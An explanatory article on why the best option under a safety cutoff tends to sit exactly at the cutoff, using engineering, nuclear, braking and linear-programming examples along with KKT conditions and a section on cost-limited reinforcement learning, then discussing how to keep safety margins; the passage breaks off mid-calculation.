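# Why the best option under a safety cutoff sits at the cutoff, and how to keep a safety margin

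## Cutoffs, slack and the point where harm begins

A safety cutoff is the minimum level of safety an option must reach to be allowed. Structural engineers work under cutoffs for the strength of beams, nuclear operators work under cutoffs for the temperature of reactor fuel, and some AI developers set cutoffs for the models they release. People choosing under a cutoff usually discard the options that fail it, then take the best performer among the rest. The winner tends to barely pass, because safety beyond the cutoff doesn't count when the remaining options are compared, and it often reduces performance. This would not be a problem if the cutoff marked exactly where harm begins and safety tests were perfect. Usually neither is true, so careful designers keep a gap, called a *safety margin*, between the options they allow and the point of harm.

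### The two-step rule

People use the rule when they shop. Someone looking for a flat excludes everything above a certain rent and then picks the nicest of the rest. Researchers who study consumer choice call the first step non-compensatory, because a sunny balcony cannot make up for a rent over the limit. Among the remaining flats, balconies and kitchens trade off against each other.

The main appeal of a safety cutoff is that it doesn't trade risk against benefit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), argues that a regulator who only weighs costs against benefits has no upper bound on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify exposing somebody to almost any danger. HSE therefore set a limit beyond which it treats a risk as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", though it allows exceptions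 for "exceptional reasons". For the risk of death, it suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

HSE did not think a limit was enough by itself. It warned that assessors with only a limit to guide them may base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, at disproportionate cost. Even below the limit, employers must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That duty makes the British framework stricter than the two-step rule, which requires no further risk reduction once an option has passed. The framework is still in use. On a page updated in June 2025, HSE says it plans to republish the framework online and does not intend to change its principles.

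The rule is also simple to apply and audit. An auditor only has to compare the option's safety score with the cutoff, without judging how much an extra unit of performance is worth. If the rule instead used a weighted score that added performance to some multiple of safety, the auditor would first have to accept the weights. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends similar clarity in its 2022 guide *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*. It says operators should define limits by quantities they can measure directly, wherever possible, and word each limit so that it is clear whether a breach has occurred. Each limit should also have a written justification and a programme of checks.

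### The rule in symbols

Let x stand for an option, f(x) for its performance, s(x) for its safety and c for the cutoff. The two-step rule is then:

maximize f(x) subject to s(x) ≥ c

Many cutoffs set a maximum harm, such as a number of milligrams, deaths or metres, instead of a minimum level of safety. This is the same rule with the sign reversed. If h(x) is the harm and H is the cap, then h(x) ≤ H is equivalent to −h(x) ≥ −H, which has the form above with s = −h and c = −H. The textbook chapter *Theory of Constrained Optimization* notes that a simple rearrangement turns any collection of "at least" and "at most" conditions into conditions of a single form.

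Most of the vocabulary comes from mathematical optimization. The *feasible set* contains all the options that pass every cutoff. A cutoff is an *active constraint* if the chosen option meets it exactly, so that s(x) = c, and inactive if the option passes with room to spare.

*Slack* is the amount by which an option clears a cutoff, which is s(x) − c for a required level of safety and H − h(x) for a cap on harm. An active constraint has zero slack, and negative slack means the option fails the cutoff. An option can have plenty of slack against one cutoff and none against another, so a claim that a design "has slack" should name the cutoff.

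HSE's limit on deaths at work is usually an inactive constraint. In 1999/2000 the annual fatality rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even the higher rate is about a thirteenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit. HSE says its limits "rarely bite", partly because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and partly because public concern often decides the matter. These rates are averages over whole industries, and some jobs within them would have had much less slack.

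### Cutoff, failure point and measured value

Somebody chooses the cutoff. The *failure point* is the level at which harm actually begins. It depends on things like steel, weather or human bodies, regardless of what the rules say, and often nobody knows it exactly. The measured value is the score that an instrument, test or calculation gives a particular option.

A hypothetical goods lift has a posted maximum load of 1,000 kg. Its cable would begin to slip at 1,600 kg, and the scale in its floor shows 900 kg. Each event below starts from these numbers and changes one of them.

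| Event | Cutoff | Failure point | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 kg | 1,600 kg | 900 kg |
| The owner puts up a stricter notice | 800 kg | 1,600 kg | 900 kg |
| The cable rusts | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | 900 kg |
| A technician corrects a scale that read too low | 1,000 kg | 1,600 kg | 1,050 kg |

Under the stricter notice, the load is forbidden, although the lift is exactly as dangerous as before. Rust is worse because no check detects it. The slack is still 100 kg and the load still passes, but the distance from the scale's reading to the point where harm begins has shrunk from 700 kg to 300 kg. When the technician corrects the scale, it shows that the load was 1,050 kg all along, which is over the limit. Any measured value can differ from the true value in this way, and the people who approved the load had no way of knowing that this one did.

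The IAEA's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) defines the safety margin, ideally, as the difference or ratio between the value at which a component fails and the actual value in the plant. Engineers often know neither value precisely, so in practice they use the difference between the regulator's acceptance criterion and the calculated value, which is the slack.

The 2003 report's standard example is the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, for which a typical criterion in a loss-of-coolant accident is a peak temperature of 1,200°C. A calculated peak of 1,200°C leaves no slack, but it doesn't necessarily mean failure, because the underlying concern is whether the fuel rods keep a shape that coolant can still cool. According to an OECD paper on nuclear safety margins, there is usually some distance between the criterion and failure because regulators set the criterion conservatively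 enough to make the probability of failure negligible.

A speed limit does not always leave the same margin. Rule 125 of The Highway Code, the British guide for road users, states in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* that the limit is an absolute maximum and does not make that speed safe in all conditions. Fog or ice can make even speeds below the limit dangerous. Rule 146 adds that drivers should not treat speed limits as a target. A cutoff can therefore lie on either side of the failure point, and meeting it is good evidence of safety only if someone has worked out which side it is on.

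The measured value deserves as much suspicion as the cutoff. Reactor operators may measure the coolant temperature and infer the cladding temperature from a correlation in the plant's safety analysis. Analysts rely on computer codes to estimate temperatures in accidents that have never happened, and the results depend on the code and the assumptions. A conservative calculation, which is deliberately pessimistic, gives a higher temperature than a best estimate of the same accident in the same reactor. According to the IAEA, five European methods for calculating uncertainty gave significantly different cladding temperatures for the same experiment, a simulated coolant leak at a Japanese test facility.

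Better calculation can also increase the estimated slack. The same IAEA report mentions several cases in which more advanced computational tools could allow a plant to raise its power with no change in the acceptance criteria. This is reasonable if the old calculation was too pessimistic. But raising the power uses up real slack, even though the better calculation did not change the reactor itself.

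Setting the failure point also requires deciding which harm counts. In the worked example in IAEA's 2022 guide, a safety system acts in time to keep the cladding below its safety limit, the temperature beyond which the fuel might release significant amounts of radioactive material, but the guide does not exclude local damage to the fuel. An engineer worried about releases would call that a success, while the plant's owner might set the failure point lower because damaged fuel has to be replaced.

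### A vehicle that must stop within 40 metres

In a simple example, a vehicle should go as fast as possible but must be able to stop within 40 m. An obstacle stands exactly 40 m away, so the cutoff is also the failure point, and the rule has no built-in safety margin.

The options are speeds v, in metres per second, and performance is simply v. If the brakes slow the vehicle at a constant rate a, it takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. The problem is therefore:

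maximize v subject to v²/(2a) ≤ 40, with an expected a of 5 m/s²

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the stopping distance is 10 m, which leaves 30 m of slack. At 15 m/s, the stopping distance is 22.5 m and the slack falls to 17.5 m. At 25 m/s, it would be 62.5 m, so that speed is outside the feasible set. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, each additional metre per second uses up more slack than the one before.

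The figure of 5 m/s² is realistic for a heavy vehicle. UN Regulation No. 13, as published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, requires buses and goods vehicles to reach a mean deceleration of 5.0 m/s² in the basic brake test. After a test that heats the brakes by reproducing a long descent, the minimum is 3.75 m/s² for the heavier class of buses and 3.3 m/s² for the heaviest goods vehicles. At 3.75 m/s², the vehicle travelling at 15 m/s would need 30 m to stop instead of 22.5 m. It would still stop in time, but only because it had enough slack. The 5 m/s² in the set-up is the expected deceleration, meaning the average, so the brakes may deliver less on a given day.

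The formula also leaves out the time before the brakes take hold. For power-assisted brakes, the regulation allows up to 0.6 seconds between the first movement of the pedal and the prescribed braking force, and a vehicle at 15 m/s can cover as much as 9 m in that time. The driver's reaction time adds further distance. To keep the arithmetic simple, the 40 m here starts at the moment of full braking.

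Rule 126 of The Highway Code deals with almost the same problem. Drivers should choose a speed at which they can stop "well within the distance you can see to be clear". "Well within" means with a safety margin, but drivers decide how large to make it. Engineers need a number for the margin, and they have three common ways of getting one.

A *factor of safety* is a ratio of capacity to load. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge whose designers calculate that it can resist twice the largest load it will meet in practice. A *design margin* is reserve capacity that designers size according to how uncertain they are about the load and the capacity. A *tightened internal threshold* is a stricter cutoff that an organization or an algorithm applies to itself, much as reactor operators set an alarm and an operating limit below the temperature at which the safety system takes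 over.

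## Predicting whether the best performer will sit at the cutoff

You can predict whether a cutoff will be active by removing it, keeping every other limit in place, and finding the best performer. If that option meets the cutoff, the cutoff does not matter, because the option is also the best of the allowed ones. If several options tie for best, only one of them needs to meet the cutoff.

If every top performer fails the cutoff and the options can vary smoothly, as speeds, doses and thicknesses do, every best allowed option sits exactly at the cutoff, provided performance does not dip on the way from the safe options to the unsafe ones. If the options instead form a fixed list, the best allowed option usually has a little slack, which tends to shrink as the list gets longer.

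Suppose the vehicle from the previous section has a top speed of 25 m/s. Without the cutoff, 25 m/s is the best option, but at that speed the vehicle cannot stop within 40 m. Speed varies smoothly, so the best allowed speed must be the one at which the vehicle takes exactly 40 m to stop.

### The mixing proof

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that x is a best allowed option and has slack, so s(x) > c. Let y be the better but unsafe option, with f(y) > f(x) and s(y) < c. Now mix the two, with a share t of y and a share 1 − t of x:

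z = (1 − t)x + ty

In the simplest case, performance and safety both mix in the same proportions:

f(z) = f(x) + t[f(y) − f(x)]

s(z) = s(x) − t[s(x) − s(y)]

For any t above zero, z performs better than x. It also passes the cutoff if t is at most [s(x) − c]/[s(x) − s(y)]. That fraction is positive because x has slack, so a small enough t above zero makes z both allowed and better than x. This contradicts the assumption that x was the best allowed option, so a best allowed option cannot have slack.

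The argument also works under weaker conditions. A mix of two options has to perform at least as well as the weighted average of their performances, a condition called *concavity*, and safety only has to change without jumps. For example, mixing nine tenths of 15 m/s with one tenth of 25 m/s gives 16 m/s, which is faster than 15 m/s and still stops in 25.6 m. An even mix gives 20 m/s and stops in exactly 40 m.

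*A Single-Loop Shifting Vector Method with Conjugate Gradient Search* (Biswas and Sharma, 2020) states that when designers optimize without accounting for uncertainty, the best solution generally lies on the boundary of a constraint. *Design Optimized*, a companion page to the textbook *Principles of Optimal Design*, explains why. Performance in design models is often monotonic, meaning that it keeps improving as a variable moves in one direction. Some limit has to stop the variable, and if only one limit can, the best design must lie on it.

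Finding active constraints in this way, before any heavy computation, is called monotonicity analysis. According to Oregon State University's *Constrained Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, an engineer who knows which constraints will be active can ignore the others and treat the active ones as equations. The vehicle problem then becomes solving v²/10 = 40. But according to the same textbook page, finding the active constraints sometimes takes repeated calculation.

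### The same result in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a *cost limit*, a cap on the average harm or cost that the trained agent may cause. Here the options are policies (the agent's possible rules for choosing actions), performance is reward, and the cutoff is the cost limit.

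Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that every best policy within the cost limit has a cost exactly equal to the limit, if at least one policy meets the limit but no policy with the highest possible reward does. They assume a finite number of situations and actions, and they discount later rewards and costs relative to earlier ones. They also assume that the agent can use any policy that depends only on its current situation, including policies that choose actions partly at random.

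Their proof is the mixing proof, with policies mixed through their *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the agent is in each situation and takes each action there, with later moments counting for less. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, so mixing two occupancy measures mixes their rewards and costs in the same proportion. Any such mix is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Fan and colleagues call the underlying idea a well-known property and trace the mathematics to a 1999 book on constrained decision processes.

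The cost in this theorem is an average, so it can meet the cutoff even when some runs are dangerous. Suppose the 40 m cap applied only to the vehicle's average stopping distance. The vehicle could then make 56.25% of its trips at 15 m/s and the rest at 25 m/s. The average would be exactly 40 m, but the vehicle would be unable to stop in time on almost 44% of its trips.

The theorem also describes the best policy, which training may not find. Developers usually train a neural network by adjusting its weights, and reward is generally not a concave function of the weights. The result applies to a network only if the network can represent a policy that is optimal among all policies, and even then training may stop at a different policy.

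Fan and colleagues designed a training method to close this gap. One part of each update raises the reward while leaving the cost unchanged, to a first approximation. The other part moves the cost towards the limit, lowering it when the agent is over the limit and raising it when the agent is under. They compared the method with two others, CRPO and ESPO, on SafetyPointGoal1-v0, a standard simulated navigation task. CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost, depending on whether the current policy meets the limit. ESPO chooses its updates by comparing the directions that would raise reward and cost.

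The new method kept the cost close to the limit and earned the highest reward, while both competing methods kept the cost well below the limit. The comparison used a single task, and the researchers do not claim that the ranking holds elsewhere. Their convergence proof covers an idealized version with exact gradients, but the version they ran estimates them. They mainly measure success by the absolute difference between the cost and the limit, so a policy slightly over the limit scores as well as one the same distance under it.

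The two rival methods stayed below the cost limit because of how they search. Neither aims for a particular distance from the limit, and a better optimizer removed most of the gap. A developer whose agent ends up well below its cost limit should not count the difference as a safety margin, because the next training method may remove it. Lowering the cost limit is a more dependable way to keep a margin.

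### The price of one unit of safety

Knowing that a cutoff is active doesn't tell anyone how much performance it costs. The standard tool for this is a set of four conditions that Kuhn and Tucker, in *Nonlinear Programming*, published in 1951. Cottle (2012) notes that William Karush had reached the same result in a master's thesis in 1939, so mathematicians now call them the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. They use an extra number, the *multiplier* λ. For the two-step rule they are:

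| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| s(x) ≥ c | The option passes the cutoff. |
| λ ≥ 0 | The multiplier is never negative. |
| λ[s(x) − c] = 0 | Either the multiplier or the slack is zero. |
| ∇f(x) + λ∇s(x) = 0 | A small change to the option gains λ units of performance for each unit of safety it gives up. |

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each variable increases. If λ is zero, the fourth condition means that performance is level at x, as at the top of a hill, so no small change would improve it, whatever the change did to safety.

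The third condition, called *complementary slackness*, says that at least one of λ and the slack must be zero. Both are zero when the cutoff falls exactly on the option that would have won without it.

*Convex Optimization* proves complementary slackness by replacing the cutoff with a score, f(x) + λ[s(x) − c], which adds λ to an option's performance for each unit of safety above c and subtracts λ for each unit below it. In most convex problems, where performance is concave and mixing two allowed options always gives another allowed option, there is a λ for which the highest score of any option, safe or unsafe, equals the best performance under the cutoff. If x* is the best allowed option, that highest score is f(x*). The score of x* itself, f(x*) + λ[s(x*) − c], cannot exceed f(x*), so λ[s(x*) − c] cannot be positive. Since neither λ nor s(x*) − c can be negative, either λ is zero, x* sits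 exactly at the cutoff, or both.

The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable performance falls as the cutoff gets stricter. Kuhn and Tucker compared multipliers to prices, and slack to the unused balance of a raw material. A factory with steel left over would pay nothing for more steel, and likewise a cutoff with slack has a multiplier of zero.

In the vehicle problem, the cutoff is a cap on stopping distance, so the fourth condition becomes f′(v) = λh′(v), where h(v) = v²/10 is the stopping distance. Performance is v itself, so f′(v) = 1. The slope of the stopping distance is v/5. That gives 1 = λv/5, so λ cannot be zero and the cutoff must be active:

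v²/10 = 40, so v = 20 m/s

λ = 5/v = 0.25 m/s per metre

The best allowed speed is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Allowing one more metre of distance raises it by about 0.25 m/s, and allowing one metre less lowers it by about the same amount.

The multiplier's estimate is exact only for very small changes to the limit. Boyd and colleagues show that in a convex problem, relaxing a limit gains at most the estimated amount, and tightening it loses at least that much. If the allowed distance fell from 40 m to 30 m, the estimated loss would be 2.5 m/s, but the best speed would drop to 17.3 m/s, a loss of nearly 2.7. Extending the distance to 50 m would gain a little under 2.4 m/s, less than the estimated 2.5. Anyone using the multiplier to estimate how much a safety margin will reduce performance should expect to lose somewhat more.

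If performance peaks inside the feasible set, the best option no longer sits at the cutoff. Suppose the operator cares about fuel and wear as well as time, and the combined score is highest at 15 m/s. That speed leaves 17.5 m of slack, so the multiplier is zero. Neither removing the cutoff nor shortening the allowed distance to 30 m would change the best speed.

That slack depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. At 3.3 m/s², the lowest of the hot-brake minimums, the vehicle would need 34 m to stop, and the cutoff would still be inactive. Below about 2.8 m/s², 15 m/s would no longer pass. On a road slippery enough to halve the expected deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the best allowed speed would be about 14.1 m/s, with zero slack.

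The choice of performance measure can therefore determine whether a cutoff is active. *Principles of Optimal Design* describes leaving something out as the easiest and most common mistake in building an optimization model. If a model counted only speed, its best option for this operator's vehicle would be at the cutoff, even though the operator would be better off well inside it.

The KKT conditions can fail when the feasible set has an awkward shape. In an example by Kuhn and Tucker, the goal is to maximize x₁ subject to x₂ ≤ (1 − x₁)³, with neither variable negative. The feasible set narrows to a sharp point at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, which is the best option, but no multiplier satisfies the fourth condition there. Relaxing the limit on x₂ by 0.001 raises the best x₁ by 0.1, which is a hundred times as much, and relaxing it by 0.000001 raises it by 0.01, which is ten thousand times as much. This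 ratio grows without bound as the relaxation shrinks, so no finite multiplier can describe it.

Such trouble cannot arise in a convex problem if at least one option passes every cutoff with slack. This requirement is called *Slater's condition*, and the vehicle problem meets it because 15 m/s passes with slack. An option is then best if and only if some multiplier satisfies all four conditions. In a problem that is not convex, an option can satisfy all four without being the best.

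### Choosing from a list

Often, two options can't be blended into an intermediate one. A hospital chooses among the ventilators on the market, and a developer chooses among the models it has trained. There may be no option between the unsafe top performer and the safe runner-up, so the best safe option usually clears the cutoff by some margin. The size of that margin depends on the number of options and on how strongly safety trades off against performance.

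In a simple model, each option has a safety score s and a performance score p, both nonnegative, with s + p ≤ 1, so a very safe option cannot perform very well. The possible options form a triangle on a graph, and the buyer's list is n points drawn uniformly at random from it. The buyer discards every option with s below the cutoff c and picks the one with the highest p from the rest.

The ideal choice would be the corner where s = c and p = 1 − c. Let y be the amount by which the winner's performance falls short of that corner:

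1. The allowed options with a shortfall of y or less lie in a small triangle at the corner, with area y²/2. The whole triangle has area 1/2, so each option has a probability of y² of landing in the small one.
2. The probability that all n options miss it is (1 − y²)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−ny²) when n is large.
3. The average shortfall is the area under that curve, √π/(2√n), or about 0.89/√n.
4. At a given shortfall y, the slack is equally likely to be anything from 0 to y, so on average it is half the shortfall.

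The winner's average slack is therefore √π/(4√n), or about 0.44/√n. It is 0.044 with 100 options and 0.0044 with 10,000, so having 100 times as many options puts the winner ten times closer to the cutoff on average. The formula doesn't depend on the cutoff, as long as plenty of options pass it.

If the cutoff is 0.5, a randomly chosen allowed option has an average slack of about 0.17, while the best of 100 has roughly a quarter of that. Assuming the best option is as safe as a typical allowed one would therefore be far too optimistic.

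The best performer ends up near the cutoff because of the trade-off between safety and performance. If the two were unrelated, the options would fill a square with sides of length 1 instead of a triangle, and the best performer among the allowed options would on average be no closer to the cutoff than the others. With a cutoff of 0.5, its average slack would be 0.25 whether there were 100 options or 10,000. A plot of safety against performance for the top candidates can show whether one falls as the other rises, and is worth making before worrying about a wide search.

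### Exceptions

Gaps between the available options make it harder to say whether a cutoff is "active". Suppose the vehicle has a speed limiter with settings of 10, 15 and 25 m/s. The best allowed setting is 15 m/s, which leaves 17.5 m of slack under the 40 m cutoff. Moving the cutoff to 30 m or 50 m doesn't change the best setting, but removing it would make 25 m/s the best setting. A cutoff can therefore determine the best choice even when that choice is well within it. *Principles of Optimal Design* notes that the definitions of activity and optimality need to be reexamined when variables can take only discrete values.

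Sometimes safety and performance rise together. A pump that vibrates less may last longer and also deliver more water. If this were true across all the options, the best performer would also be the safest, and it would pass the cutoff if any option did. That is rarely true, because a designer who is optimizing first makes the changes that improve both, leaving only choices where safety and performance conflict.

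Another limit may also stop the search before it reaches the cutoff. If the vehicle's gearing held it to 17 m/s, it would stop in 28.9 m, with 11.1 m to spare. Similarly, public concern often restricts the risk of death before HSE's limits do. The test therefore removes only the cutoff in question.

The last exception is a dip in performance. Suppose an engine runs better at 25 m/s than at 12 m/s, but every speed from 13 to 20 m/s is worse than 12 m/s. The best allowed speed is then 12 m/s, which leaves 25.6 m of slack, even though the unsafe speed of 25 m/s performs better. The mixing proof fails because a small step from 12 towards 25 m/s reduces performance. If the engineers smoothed out the dip, the best allowed speed could jump to the cutoff, which would remove the slack without any change to the safety rules.

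### Several cutoffs at once

Real designs usually face several cutoffs, and the best option can have zero slack against more than one of them. The clearest case is a linear program, in which performance and every limited quantity are weighted sums of the variables. The feasible set then has flat sides, and if it has corners and a best option exists, at least one best option lies at a corner. With two variables, a corner is where two limits meet, so an option there has zero slack against both.

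A hypothetical plant makes x tonnes of one product and y tonnes of another each day, and earns £3,000 a tonne from the first and £2,000 a tonne from the second. Each tonne of either product gives off 1 kg of fumes, and fumes are capped at 10 kg. The first product needs 2 units of cooling per tonne and the second needs 1, and cooling is capped at 16 units. The plant can safely store at most 8 tonnes of the second product.

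| Limit | Used at the best plan (x = 6, y = 4) | Slack | Price of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fumes, 10 kg | 10 kg | 0 | £1,000 |
| Cooling, 16 units | 16 units | 0 | £1,000 |
| Storage, 8 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 4 tonnes | £0 |

The best plan earns £26,000 a day. The prices follow from the fourth KKT condition, which here requires the fumes and cooling used by a tonne to be worth what the tonne earns. For the first product, one unit of fumes and two of cooling are worth £3,000, and for the second, one of each is worth £2,000. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London prove that in a linear program, a plan and a set of prices are both optimal if the plan meets all its limits, the prices meet the limits of the matching price problem, and the two satisfy complementary slackness.

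The removal test still works in convex problems if the planner drops one cutoff at a time. Without the fumes cap, the best plan would give off 12 kg, so that cap is active. Removing the storage limit doesn't change the best plan. The test can mislead when two cutoffs are duplicates, so the planner should remove duplicates together. If two regulators both cap fumes at 10 kg, removing only one cap makes no difference, even though both have zero slack.

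Requiring high reliability still leaves the best design at a boundary, because the required reliability becomes a new cutoff. Biswas and Sharma give a test problem with two design variables and three constraints, each of which must hold with a reliability index of at least 3.0 (a higher index means a lower chance of failure). One established method found a design with indices of about 3.00 and 3.03 on two of the constraints, and no failures on the third in a million simulated trials. The requirement made the design safer, but the optimizer left almost no slack on the first two constraints.

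In *Remarks on Sufficiency of Constraint-Bound Solutions in Optimal Design*, Papalambros (1993) observes that early design models often have solutions with as many active constraints as variables. These constraints alone then fix the design, and such models typically give little insight into trade-offs. Papalambros recommends spotting these cases early so that designers can revise the model.

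## Working out how often an option at the cutoff is unsafe

If the cutoff is also the failure point, and errors in estimating safety are equally likely in either direction, an option at the cutoff is unsafe half the time. The figure is often higher, because options that only just pass tend to be ones whose safety somebody has overestimated. It can be much lower if the cutoff is far enough on the safe side of the failure point.

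### The 50% result

At its best allowed speed of 20 m/s, the vehicle stops within 40 m only if its brakes deliver at least their average deceleration of 5 m/s². If the actual deceleration varies symmetrically around that average, it is too low on half the stops, and the vehicle hits the obstacle.

However much the brakes vary, the vehicle would fail to stop in time on half its stops, though more consistent brakes would make it overshoot by a shorter distance. Even if the brakes deliver only 1% less braking than average, the vehicle needs 40.4 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 2 m/s, a tenth of its original speed. If they deliver 10% less, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s (about 23 km/h).

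Overrunning "half the time" can mean two things. If deceleration varies from one stop to the next, for example because the road is sometimes wet, every vehicle overruns on about half its stops. If deceleration varies between vehicles instead, half the fleet overruns every time and the other half never does. In that case, an operator who tested only one vehicle could see no overruns and would learn almost nothing about the others.

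An option that sits at several cutoffs is more likely to be unsafe. The best plan for the chemical plant in the previous section was exactly at the limits for both fumes and cooling. If the plant has an even chance of exceeding each limit, and the errors are independent, it stays within both only a quarter of the time. A design at five such limits would meet all of them about 3% of the time.

The figure of one half depends on symmetry, and many harms are lopsided. An AI agent can meet a limit on its average cost even though some of its runs are dangerous. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst runs of agents trained by five standard methods on simulated navigation tasks. Agents trained with one method, CPO, had an average cost of 19 against a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139. The other four methods exceeded even the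 average limit. Across all the tasks, the worst tenth of runs had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. An average cost below the limit is therefore weak evidence that any single run will be safe.

### Structures optimized without uncertainty

Engineers call an optimization *deterministic* if it treats every load, dimension and material strength as exactly known. Agarwal, Gano and colleagues report in *Homotopy methods for constraint relaxation in unilevel reliability based design optimization* that the resulting designs usually have a high probability of failure, particularly when they sit at the limits set by the constraints that guard against failure. *Reliability Optimal Design of B-pillar in Side Impact* (2016) describes the same problem in cars. Optimizing a door pillar against a standard crash test often produces a design at the limit, which then misses its reliability requirement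 because real crashes vary in speed and angle.

Patnaik, Pai and Coroneos (2009), in *Reliability-Based Design Optimization of a Composite Airframe Component*, give a formula that shows how high the probability can be. For a part that must not be stressed beyond its strength, the requirement is:

average stress + φ × (combined standard deviation of stress and strength) ≤ average strength

φ depends on the reliability the designer wants. For a reliability of 50%, φ is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary deterministic constraint. A designer who uses average values in that constraint and leaves no slack has therefore chosen a reliability of 50%, perhaps without knowing it.

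Patnaik and colleagues also calculated how much weight extra reliability would add to a steel plate from an aircraft's stabilizer. They gave the loads, material properties and thicknesses a standard deviation of 10% each. The lightest plate with 50% reliability, which is the one at the cutoff, weighed 3.22 lb. A reliability of 90% required about 4 lb. Reducing failures to one in 1,000 required between 5.16 and 5.96 lb, depending on the method of calculation, or 60% to 85% more than the plate at the cutoff.

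### Tiny errors in 90 linear programs

An optimal plan can fail badly even when its data are almost perfect. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied how small errors in the data would affect the optimal plans for 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a library of test problems.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) works through the most fragile case, PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of some of the variables to be at least 23.4. The optimal plan, computed with the solver CPLEX, meets it exactly, to within the computer's precision.

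Most of the weights are numbers like 15.79081 and 84.644257. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that such numbers usually describe industrial processes or forecasts of demand, so nobody is likely to know them to more than three or four digits. They therefore assumed that each could be wrong by up to 0.1%. In the worst case, the sum falls 104.9 below the requirement, a shortfall of about 450% of the requirement.

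The plan is this fragile because the 23.4 is a small difference between two large numbers. Multiplying the weights by the values in the plan gives roughly 104,958 − 104,935. The first number has a weight of exactly 1, so the researchers treated it as certain. But a 0.1% error in the second number is about 105, more than four times the difference.

In the worst case, every error goes in the harmful direction, which is unlikely. So Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of random errors, with each error equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1% and +0.1%.

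| Result for constraint 372 | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of a violation | 50% |
| Probability of a violation above 150% of the requirement | 18% |
| Average violation | 125% of the requirement |

The average seems to cover only the cases with a violation. If the other half, which have no violation, are counted as zero, the weights and plan printed in the book imply an average of about 60%. As in the vehicle result, the figure in the first row is 50% because the plan has zero slack and the errors are symmetric.

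Better data would not fully solve the problem, because operators cannot carry out a plan exactly. Setting a valve 0.1% too high has the same effect on the constraint as a 0.1% error in the corresponding weight.

In 13 of the 90 problems, errors of 0.01% could cause some constraint to be violated by more than 50%. The violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13, and reached 210,000% in PILOT4, the most extreme case. Violations stayed below 50% in the other 77 problems, so not all optimal plans are this fragile, but it is hard to tell from the plans alone which ones are.

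The researchers recomputed each plan to satisfy its constraints for every possible combination of errors up to 0.1%, an approach called *robust optimization*. This worsened the objective by less than 1% for every NETLIB problem. They called the result surprising, and it may not carry over to problems with larger errors. The aircraft plate had to become at least 60% heavier to protect it against variation with a standard deviation of 10%.

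### Why a reading at the cutoff is probably too high

So far, the errors have been symmetric around the expected value, but selection can break that symmetry. Suppose the true safety scores of a large batch of components follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Components with true scores below 60 are harmful, and the cutoff is also 60. The instrument is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 5. One component gets a reading of exactly 60.

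1. Real differences between components account for 10²/(10² + 5²) = 80% of the variance in the readings.
2. The reading is 10 points above the batch mean, and on average 80% of that gap is real. The component's expected true safety is therefore 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58.
3. The remaining uncertainty about the true score has a standard deviation of 10 × √0.2, or about 4.5.
4. The failure point is 2 points above the expected score, which is 0.45 standard deviations. The probability that the true score is below 60 is therefore 67%.

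A reading of 60 could come from a true score of 55 and an error of +5, or from a true score of 65 and an error of −5. The two errors are equally likely, but the batch contains about 2.7 times as many components near 55 as near 65, so 55 is the more likely of the two. Unusually high readings are partly luck, and the true values tend to lie closer to the average. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

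The direction of the effect depends on the batch's mean. If the mean were 70 instead of 50, a reading of 60 would more likely be too low than too high, and the probability of harm would fall to 33%. Anyone interpreting a borderline result therefore needs to know how safe the candidates usually are, because a borderline option is most likely to be unsafe when most of the candidates are unsafe.

In the original batch, about 33% of the components that pass are truly unsafe. A component right at the cutoff is twice as likely to be unsafe. A buyer who picked a passing component at random would face the lower risk, but the two-step rule tends to pick one near the cutoff.

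Choosing for performance can raise the risk further, because when performance conflicts with safety, good performance is evidence of low safety. Suppose a component's performance is 100 minus its true safety, plus some unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 5. A component with a true safety of 60 has a performance of 40 on average. If the component with a safety reading of 60 has a performance of 45, that performance is more typical of a true safety of 55. Combining the reading and the performance with what is known about the batch gives an expected true safety of 56.7 and an 84% probability that the component is unsafe.

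If performance and safety were unrelated, the performance score would add no information and the probability would stay at 67%. If they rose together, choosing the better performer would lower the risk. Laboratories can reduce the risk in all three cases by setting a stricter limit for the reading than for the true value, and the gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

### Trying again until something passes

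Testing many options gives luck more chances. Suppose a test catches 95% of unsafe variants of a product, so each unsafe variant has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tests 50 unsafe variants and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

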